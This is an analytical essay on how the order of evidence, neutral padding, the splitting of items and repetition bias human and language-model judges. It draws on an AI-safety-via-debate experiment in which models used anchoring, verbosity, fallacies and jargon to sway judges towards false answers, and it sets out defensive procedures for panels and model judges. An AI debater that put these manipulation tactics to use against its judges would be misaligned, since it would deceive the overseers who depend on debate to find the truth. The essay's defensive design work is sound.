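If a judge has a prior weight of 0.8, each neutral item at the end of a case shrinks their log-odds by a fifth. This moves their probability towards 0.50 but never past it, so neutral items at the end can't change a verdict that depends only on which side of 0.50 the judge is on.

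Neutral items can change the verdict when the threshold is higher. Suppose the judge convicts at 0.90 or above and has reached 0.95 after all the probative evidence. One neutral item lowers this to 0.91 and a second lowers it to 0.87, so the judge acquits. Even overwhelming evidence gives limited protection against this if the defence can keep adding neutral items, since it takes only four to fall below the threshold from 0.99 and six from 0.999.

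Padding at the end helps the defence here because the defence needs only doubt. The prosecution cannot use it to reach 0.90, since neutral items never move the judge away from 0.50. But padding can help the accusing side when the threshold is low. If an agency investigates any report with at least a 0.10 probability of being forged, two neutral items can raise that probability from 0.05 to 0.13 and trigger an investigation. A designer can tell who benefits from padding by checking which side wins if the judge is at 0.50.

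Neutral items in the middle of a case are more dangerous, because they weaken only the evidence that came before them. Suppose the judge hears an item worth +2 and then one worth −1, and ends at a 0.65 probability of forgery. If the side arguing against forgery inserts three neutral facts before its own item, the +2 item loses weight and the final probability is 0.45. The weaker item now outweighs the stronger one, although the neutral facts alone did not push the judge past 0.50.

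Adding neutral facts can undo much of the benefit of alternation. In the four-item example, the last speaker reached 0.63. Three neutral facts just before the final item would raise that to 0.78, and an unlimited number would bring it close to 0.88. An advocate who also controls the whole order could approach 0.94 by putting the neutral facts between the opposing items and the favourable ones.

A judge who expects advocates to use their best material may take padding as a sign that they have nothing better, as in the weak evidence effect. The model leaves out this possible check on the strategy.

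Drug advertising provides a real example of padding with true statements. American rules require advertisements to list a drug's frequent side effects as well as its serious ones. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested a real commercial for Cymbalta, a drug for depression, on 804 people. Half heard the full 78-second commercial, and half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe overall, although they had heard the same serious ones plus the three minor ones.

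The effect was small in that experiment, at 0.17 standard deviations, and averaged 0.285 across six experiments with 2,855 people. People who heard the full Cymbalta commercial recalled more of the serious side effects than the others did, so inattention does not explain the effect. In another experiment, printing the serious side effects in large red type removed it.

A minor side effect is weak evidence of harm rather than neutral information, so adding a headache to a list that includes strokes should not make a drug seem safer. Some participants may have taken "overall severity" to mean the average severity of the listed items, which does fall when a minor one is added. However, the result also appeared in an experiment whose ratings included how safe the drug would be to take.

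Sivanathan and Kakkar found no significant difference between listing the minor side effects before the serious ones and listing them after. This result fits a judge who averages the whole list better than it fits one with a prior weight below 1, but the comparison had only 200 people and could have missed a modest difference. If judges do average, an institution gains nothing by making advocates present their irrelevant material first.

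In the Cymbalta experiment, people who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe but did not find the drug significantly more attractive. Sivanathan and Kakkar instead report an indirect effect, in which people who thought the side effects were less severe liked the drug more.

### Splitting and repeating an item

An advocate can present a strong item as one fact or as several. An item worth +2 might consist of two independent observations worth +1 each. A Bayesian gives them a total of 2 either way. The judge with a prior weight of 0.8 multiplies the first observation's value by 0.8 when the second arrives, so the total is 0.8 × 1 + 1 = 1.8.

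Finer divisions lose more:

| Number of equal parts | Total log-odds | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

An advocate therefore does better to present supporting facts together, while an opponent benefits from questions that draw them out one at a time. However, splitting the facts helps the advocate when strong opposing evidence has just been presented, because each extra part further discounts that evidence, much as a neutral fact would. If the judge's log-odds are −2 when the item arrives, presenting it whole raises them to 0.40, while presenting it in halves raises them to 0.52.

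The loss from splitting depends on the judge reading each part correctly, which people often do not. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people single pieces of evidence of 16 different strengths. People treated weak evidence as stronger than it was and strong evidence as weaker. The switch came at evidence that should move a judge from 0.50 to 0.64. On average, the results followed this rule:

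perceived log-odds = 0.88 × (true log-odds)^0.76

By this rule, people treat an item worth 2 as worth 1.49, and an item worth 1 as worth 0.88. Two items worth 1 would add up to 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.58, so splitting the stronger item would help slightly. But Augenblick and colleagues found that people respond too little to the number of pieces of evidence, which could cancel this gain.

Splitting also helps with a judge who is slow to change their mind. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) studies judges who move only part of the way from their current belief to the one that Bayes' rule gives. Suppose a judge at 0.50 always moves half the way. For an item worth +2, Bayes' rule would take the judge to 0.88, so the judge moves to 0.69. Two items worth +1 each take the judge first to 0.62 and then to 0.71.

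The difference is larger when the verdict requires near-certainty. This judge reaches only 0.75 after seeing conclusive proof once, which is not enough to convict at 0.90. Seeing the proof a second time takes the judge to 0.875, and seeing it a third time takes the judge to 0.94. Azrieli and Das prove that in several standard situations an advocate can gain by releasing information to such judges in stages, but can never gain this way with a Bayesian judge. Their advocate also designs the investigations that produce the evidence and can order another one after seeing a result, and so has more freedom than an advocate with a fixed pool of evidence.

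Repetition moves a judge much further if the judge mistakes it for new evidence. With a prior weight of 0.8, a judge who counted each restatement of an item worth +1 as a new item would reach 0.92 after hearing it three times and approach 0.99 with further repetition. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove that an advocate with an unlimited number of signals can lead a judge to any belief if the judge treats related signals as independent but otherwise updates correctly. The ranges calculated for order and padding therefore do not apply to a judge who cannot tell when two statements have the same source.

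### When early evidence counts for more

An advocate who follows this advice before a judge who gives more weight to evidence heard first will damage their case. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, reported this primacy effect in an experiment designed to follow courtroom procedure more closely than earlier experiments had.

Primacy can come from a prior weight above 1 or from attention that fades as the case goes on. The table compares the original judge with two others. One has a prior weight of 1.1, and the other gives each item, including neutral ones, 80 per cent of the attention given to the previous item.

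| | Prior weight of 0.8 | Prior weight of 1.1 | Fading attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best place for a strong item | Last | First | First |
| Range if one side controls the order | 0.24–0.76 | 0.32–0.68 | 0.24–0.76 |
| Range if the sides alternate | 0.37–0.63 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.37–0.63 |
| Who gains from alternation | Last speaker | First speaker | First speaker |
| Belief of 0.95 after two neutral items | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
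| Total for an item worth +2 in two halves | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Under both kinds of primacy, each side should lead with its stronger item, which reverses the earlier advice about order. The effect of padding depends on the cause of the primacy. With a prior weight of 1.1, neutral items help the prosecution, because two of them would raise a belief of 0.88 to 0.92 and produce a conviction. With fading attention, neutral items weaken the evidence that follows them but don't affect evidence already heard, so a defence that wants doubt should present them first.

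An advocate who does not know which kind of judge they face could lose as much as they hoped to gain. This uncertainty protects an institution only while advocates are unfamiliar with its judges. A debater who has argued before the same language model thousands of times, or who can run private swap tests on it, will know which advice to follow.

### A debate experiment limited to the facts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far presentation can sway people who judge debates. They analysed the choices of 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. Language models argued both sides in six alternating speeches, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The models had instructions to keep to the facts of the story, though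 they could interpret them differently.

In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques: anchoring, verbosity, logical fallacies or jargon. Each technique sometimes supported the true side and sometimes the false one. People chose the first speaker 66.9 per cent of the time when that speaker used a technique, and 49.7 per cent when the second speaker did. The average shift towards the side using a technique was half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

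The evidence for each technique on its own is weaker:

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |

None of these shifts is statistically significant. Fallacies and jargon also have little to do with the arrangement of true evidence, so anchoring and verbosity are the more relevant effects here.

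Neither anchoring nor verbosity matches the calculations exactly. In anchoring, the debater returned to the same early interpretation in later speeches and treated it as the standard for judging everything else, which is closer to repetition than to moving an item to the front of the case. Verbosity added another reason to believe the accusation, along with supporting facts, rather than neutral ones. A Bayesian judge might properly respond to those additions, so the 11.1-point shift cannot be read as a response to padding.

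Two features of the design probably made the shifts larger. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if its technique changed the choice of at least one of six language models in the intended direction and changed none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the extra reason in a verbose argument. The screening suits a worst-case estimate, because a determined debater could also test arguments on models before using them, but the lack of a reply does not, since a real opponent would probably respond.

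In the original debates, which used no technique, people chose the first speaker 70.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker used a technique. The whole effect therefore seems to come from debates in which the second speaker used one. Only 72 people judged the original debates, so this pattern may be due to chance, but the experiment does not clearly show that the techniques helped first speakers.

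Speaking order seemed to matter more than any technique. People chose correctly 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. In the debates without a technique, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. If speaking order caused this difference, it is a primacy effect, which would put the last speaker at a disadvantage.

Liu and colleagues say that their balanced design rules out confounding, because the true side spoke first in two stories (about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace) and second in the other two (about a briefcase and a school trophy). Among the people who explained their choices, accuracy was 72 and 66 per cent in the first pair and 29 and 51 per cent in the second. But because the study never reversed the order within a story, this difference could come from speaking order or from the particular debates.

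The difficulty of the original mysteries does not seem to explain it. On the website that published them, 82 and 58 per cent of readers' votes on the culprits in the first pair were "guilty", compared with 66 and 88 per cent in the second, so the second pair was, if anything, easier for people who read the whole story. But the judges in the experiment read only the debates, and the first speaker may have had the more persuasive case in most of them by chance, which would not be surprising with four stories.

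When the six language models judged the four original debates, they chose the second speaker 15 times out of 24, which does not support a general first-speaker advantage. Models and people may respond to order differently, as they do in other tasks, but repeating the same four debates with the speaking order swapped would have shown whether either group was responding to order at all.

Only 30 per cent of people correctly identified which side had used one of the techniques, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48 per cent compared with 63 per cent). Noticing a technique may have helped them resist it, but people who already disbelieved a side may also have been readier to call it biased. An institution should not count on judges to detect an unfair presentation, particularly when every statement in it is true.

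## Choosing a procedure that reduces the effects

A designer can change when the judge answers, who speaks last, how many orders of the evidence the institution tries, and how much irrelevant material reaches the judge. Most of these changes help with either order effects or dilution, but not both. Each has drawbacks and can fail in a way the designer can watch for.

### When to ask for a judgement

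Having adjudicators make one judgement, after all the evidence, is the safer default. In the Polish cases, an interim rating roughly doubled the order effect, and Qiao and Lagnado found a clear effect only when people judged every item as it arrived.

Suppose a judge discounts earlier evidence only after giving an answer, as Benjamin and colleagues suggested people might, and multiplies the log-odds by 0.8 each time. The judge hears five items that each lower the log-odds by 1, then five that each raise them by 1, so the correct probability is 0.50. A judge who answers only at the end gives this probability. One extra answer at the halfway point raises the final probability to 0.73, and answering after every item raises it to 0.91. Removing interim questions will help real institutions less than this, because people who answered only once still showed recency in several experiments.

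When judges answer only at the end, the institution loses the interim answers it needs to estimate a judge's prior weight, though it can collect them in practice cases instead. If judges who answer only at the end still show an order shift in a swap test, the timing of the question was not the main problem.

Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self-review*, studied junior auditors deciding whether a company could stay in business. The auditors showed recency, but a simple review of their own work just before answering eliminated it. Auditors who did the review were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own judgement.

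A judge's own review of the evidence should come after the parties have finished, as the last step before the verdict. *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence* reports that auditors who made their own estimate after hearing the figure a company's managers preferred were less swayed by it. Making the estimate beforehand did not reduce the figure's influence, and recency explains the difference.

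### Who speaks last

English and American criminal courts let opposite sides speak last. In the Crown Court, which tries serious cases in England and Wales, *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* put the defendant's closing speech after the prosecutor's. The prosecutor may make a closing speech only if the defendant has a lawyer, the defendant has called someone else as a witness about the facts, or the court permits it. New rules replaced these in October 2025, but *A Guide to the Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* lists no change to the order of speeches.

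In US federal courts, the government gives its closing argument first, the defence follows, and the government then replies (*Rule 29.1. Closing Argument*, U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2015). The prosecution normally presents its evidence first in both England and the United States, so recency in the evidence should favour the defendant. The order of closing speeches adds to that advantage in England and works against it in the United States.

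Kerzetski (2020), in *Suggest Change to Fed. R. Civ. P. 29.1*, asked the federal rules committee to abolish the government's reply, and attached a 2000 article by the law professor John Mitchell. Supporters of the reply usually argue that the side with the burden of proof deserves the last chance to persuade, which Mitchell disputes. They also argue that a defendant can appeal over misconduct in the government's reply, whereas the government has no remedy if the defence misbehaves in a final speech. Mitchell objects that American trials otherwise give the formal advantages to the defendant, to protect the innocent. Minnesota used to give defendants the last word in every criminal trial, but later allowed the prosecution to reply.

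The burden of proof is a poor reason to give the prosecution a psychological advantage. If giving the prosecution the last word adds 0.5 to a judge's log-odds of guilt, evidence that justifies a probability of 0.85 will produce a judgement of 0.90, so the prosecution will need less proof than the law intends. The side that the worse kind of mistake would harm should speak last if judges show recency, and first if they show primacy. If both mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a debate between two AI systems, tossing a coin to decide the order is fairer.

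Whoever speaks last should also have to set out their case earlier. In *United States v. Smith* (2020), which Justia summarises, an appeal court held that a trial judge was wrong to let the government skip its opening argument and keep its reply, because this made it harder for the defendant to answer, but it upheld the conviction. Some American judges let the defence speak again if the prosecutor has saved most of the argument for the reply.

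A fixed speaking order requires no extra work but biases every case in the same direction. Deciding the order by coin toss spreads the bias evenly between the sides, although the bias still affects individual verdicts. It also lets the institution check for an order effect by counting how often the last speaker wins. If order makes no difference, the last speaker's share of wins over 400 cases will fall outside 45 to 55 per cent only about one time in twenty.

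### Averaging over orders

An institution can obtain judgements on the same evidence in opposite orders and average the log-odds. In the prior-weight model, an item at position k in a series of n keeps ω^(n−k) of its weight. When the series is reversed, it keeps ω^(k−1). The average is:

share of weight kept = ½ × (ω^(n−k) + ω^(k−1))

With two items and a prior weight of 0.8, both items keep 0.9 of their weight, so the order effect disappears. With ten items, it does not:

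| Position | Original order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Positions 6 to 10 mirror these averages. An advocate who knows the procedure can still weaken an opponent's best item by placing it in the middle. In a balanced case with five items worth +1 and five worth −1, an advocate who controls a single order can get the judge to 0.91. Averaging with the reverse order cuts this to 0.64.

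Random orders solve the problem because every item is equally likely to land in every position. Each item then keeps 0.45 of its weight on average, and the advocate's arrangement no longer matters. A small sample of orders will still favour one side by chance. In the balanced case, the average of 20 unrelated random orders has a typical error of 0.20 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points. Running 10 random orders forwards and backwards also takes 20 runs, but the typical error falls to 0.08, or about 2 points. Most of the error cancels because if an order favours one side, its reverse favours the other.

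Reordering the evidence does not undo the effect of padding it with neutral items. Suppose ten items have a total weight of +4, which should take a judge from even odds to 0.98. Averaging over random orders gives 0.86. If an advocate adds ten neutral items, the average share of the weight that the judge keeps falls from 0.45 to 0.25, and the result falls to 0.73. The designer could scale the answer back up, but only with a good estimate of the judge's prior weight, ω. With 20 items, assuming ω is 0.8 when it is actually 0.88 would overstate the log-odds by 56 per cent.

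Averaging a language model's answers over different orders of the evidence takes computing time. The causal-masking theorems rule out averaging over every order of a long case, but not over a sample of orders. A human institution needs several judges who receive the evidence in different orders and answer before they talk to each other, which is hard to arrange in a live hearing. The designer of the procedure also has to keep together any items that make sense only in sequence.

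Results that vary widely between orders are a warning, even if their average looks reasonable. The institution can draw a second set of random orders for some cases and check whether the verdict changes. If it often does, the institution is using too few orders.

### Judging each item separately

Both effects come from the way a judge combines evidence, so an institution could have a computer combine it instead. For each item, someone who has seen none of the other evidence estimates how probable the item is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The computer divides the first estimate by the second to get a likelihood ratio, then adds the logarithms of the ratios for all the items.

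Scoring each item of evidence separately and then adding the scores should, in principle, remove both recency and dilution, whatever caused them. Nobody carries an earlier belief from one item to the next, and irrelevant facts add zero to the sum.

It also requires judgements that people find difficult. Asking for frequencies may help. Adjudicators could be asked how many of 100 forged reports would carry a date when the inspector was abroad, and how many of 100 genuine ones would. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reports less dilution in auditors' fraud judgements when they worked with frequencies instead of probabilities. Some dilution remained, and the improvement came mainly when the irrelevant facts were favourable to the client, which is the kind a dishonest client would supply.

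Adding the weights gives the wrong result when items depend on one another. For Ana's and Ben's statements about the late report, the computer would multiply the odds by 16 instead of 6. The remedy is to judge related statements as a group, or to ask how likely Ben's statement is once Ana has made hers. But ten items form 45 pairs, and someone who knows the whole case has to decide which pairs matter.

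Judging each item on its own can also lead adjudicators to misjudge its strength, as in the overestimates that Sanborn and colleagues found. Small errors can add up to a wrong verdict. A judge who gives each of 20 irrelevant facts a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.87. Many weak items can also wrongly outweigh one strong item. Suppose one side has 20 items worth 0.1 each and the other has a single item worth 3. The single item should win, 3 to 2. But if Augenblick's rule for how people misjudge strength holds for items that weak, people will score the 20 items at 3.1 in total and the single item at 2.0. An advocate would then gain by filling the record with slightly helpful details.

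The designer can look for these errors by including facts known to be irrelevant and checking that their likelihood ratios average about 1. The designer can also test whether the sums can be trusted by having some pairs of items judged together as well as separately. If the errors are consistent, cases with known answers can be used to correct them. Another drawback is that nobody considers the case as a whole. The parties may find this unacceptable, and the procedure may miss an explanation that only makes sense when the facts are put together.

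### Removing irrelevant material first

Telling judges to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones is easy, but it may not reduce dilution. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reports three experiments with 259 people in which such instructions did not reduce it. The effect disappeared only when people actively removed the irrelevant items before making a judgement.

This counts against the conversational explanation of dilution, under which deciding that a fact is irrelevant should neutralise it. However, *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reported an experiment that supported that explanation. Removing irrelevant facts is still the safer choice for a designer, because it worked without depending on what judges assume about the speaker.

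A clerk could remove the material before the judge sees it, but deciding what to remove is difficult. Eilifsen and colleagues asked seven experienced audit managers to classify 41 facts related to fraud, and the managers did not always agree on which ones were relevant. A fact may also become relevant only in combination with another. Blue ink on the signature is irrelevant until somebody shows that the inspector's office used only black pens. The clerk therefore needs to know the whole record, and both sides need a chance to object.

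To check the clerk's work, the institution can give some judges the removed items after all the other evidence. If their judgements move towards 0.50, the removed items probably dilute the other evidence. If they become more extreme or cross 0.50, the clerk may have removed something that mattered, or something irrelevant that fits a stereotype.

Another remedy is to ask judges to consider the opposite conclusion. In an experiment that compared six sets of instructions, with and without irrelevant facts, only this instruction eliminated dilution. Asking people to be unbiased or to explain their judgement to others did not. The researchers suggest that the opposite conclusion gives people a second reference point, which they can use to correct their judgement.

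The result for explanations fits Tetlock and Boettger's finding that accountability made dilution worse. Eilifsen and colleagues also describe two 1997 studies in which accountability made no difference to dilution in auditors. In one of them, time pressure reduced dilution, but a rushed judge may also miss relevant evidence.

Considering the opposite takes only a few minutes. However, it could close the gap between judgements of padded and unpadded cases by making people less confident in the unpadded ones, without making either judgement more accurate. Testing it on cases with known answers would show whether this happens.

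### Rewriting the evidence for a model

Telling models to be impartial or careful did not remove recency in the Polish cases, but changing the text they read may do more. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave three Qwen models 500 invented disputes about facts such as which cabinet held a reference binder. To test the effect of order, the researchers put a trusted early record before or after some later reports, without changing the stated times of the events.

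They added one of the texts in the table, or nothing, just before the question. The irrelevant structure consisted of source labels and organisational text about as long as the ledger. The ledger and the prose contained the same facts, including each source's track record, but the ledger organised them by source. The figures show by how many percentage points reversing the order changed one answer's share of choices.

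| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant structure | 34.9 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts restated in prose | 26.4 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Ledger of facts by source | 26.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 26.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

In the two larger models, which favoured later text, irrelevant structure alone removed more than half of the order effect, so much of the benefit may come from separating the evidence from the question. Restating the facts removed most of the remaining effect, and organising them as a ledger made a further significant difference only in Qwen3.5-27B.

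The smallest model gave more weight to earlier text, and every addition made its order effect larger. An institution that adopted the ledger because it worked on a larger model could increase the order effect in a smaller one.

The weighting rule was an instruction to the models to consider each source's track record and the quality and independence of the evidence, and not to let the order of the text decide the answer by itself. It did not significantly change the order effect beyond what the ledger did, but it made the larger models give far more weight to which source had been right more often in the past.

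The rule that repeated reports of the same evidence are not independent did not stop double counting. When a second speaker passed on the same report, Qwen3.5-27B's choices still moved by 13.6 points, compared with 6.6 when Zhang and colleagues added nothing. A designer should therefore merge duplicate reports before giving them to the model.

Some newer models may not need a ledger to avoid order effects. Without any added procedure, order changed the choices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol by only 0.2 points in the 300 most tightly controlled disputes. The average effect on GPT-5.4 was 13.8 points, but it was 1.7 points when the reports concerned an early event and 26.0 when they concerned a later one. A test with only one kind of dispute could therefore miss the problem.

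Most of these disputes had no correct answer, so a smaller order effect does not prove better judgement. When a trusted record settled the dispute, all three Qwen models were right every time, with or without the added text.

The main drawback is having to write the ledger. Zhang and colleagues generated theirs automatically from the facts behind each invented dispute, but a person or model working from a real file will sometimes omit something or attribute it to the wrong source. The ledger has also failed if reordering its rows changes the verdict, or if the verdict changes when someone else prepares the ledger from the same file.

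### A human panel and a model judge

Suppose a panel of four people decides whether inspectors have forged their reports. It finds forgery only if it judges the probability to be at least 0.90, because a wrong finding would end someone's career. The panel can work from written evidence and has time for about 20 cases a year.

A clerk first removes irrelevant material and groups statements that share a source. Two panel members then read the groups in a random order, and the other two read them in reverse. Nobody gives an interim verdict. If there are closing speeches, the inspector's side speaks last. Item-by-item scoring would be a poor choice here because it would require many judgements per case, and the panel has few past cases with known answers to correct its errors.

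Each member then reviews the evidence, writes down the best case for the opposite conclusion and gives one probability before any discussion. Experienced members are preferable, since *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that experience reduced recency in auditors.

Suppose the two members who read the evidence in one order give probabilities of 0.92 and 0.94, and the two who read it in reverse give 0.75 and 0.80. The average log-odds are 1.92, a probability of 0.87, so the panel makes no finding. If everyone had read the evidence in the first order, the panel probably would have made one. With only two people in each group, the gap between the groups may reflect personal differences, so the institution should record it in every case and look for a pattern over several years.

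Suppose a language model judges 5,000 debates a year between AI systems, and tests show both recency and dilution effects in its judgements. The model can easily judge the same debate many times, so the designer can try two procedures on several hundred past debates with known answers. One scores groups of related statements separately and adds the results. The other removes irrelevant statements, puts the rest in a ledger and averages the model's judgements over different row orders. The designer keeps whichever procedure gives more accurate probabilities.

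If the ledger performs best, the model judges each debate twice, once with the rows in a random order and once with that order reversed. In the balanced ten-item case, the typical error of one such pair was 0.24 in log-odds. The institution accepts the result if the pair's average is more than 0.75 (about three times that error) from the threshold for a verdict. Otherwise it runs nine more pairs. If the average is still close to the threshold, a person reviews the debate.

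For one debate in every 50, the institution also runs a copy with ten irrelevant statements and one duplicate added before the clearing-up stage. Neither addition should change the judgement by more than it varies between repeated runs of the original. If the copies drift towards 0.50, the clearing-up stage is not removing all the irrelevant statements. If they drift towards the side whose evidence was duplicated, the model is probably counting the same evidence twice.
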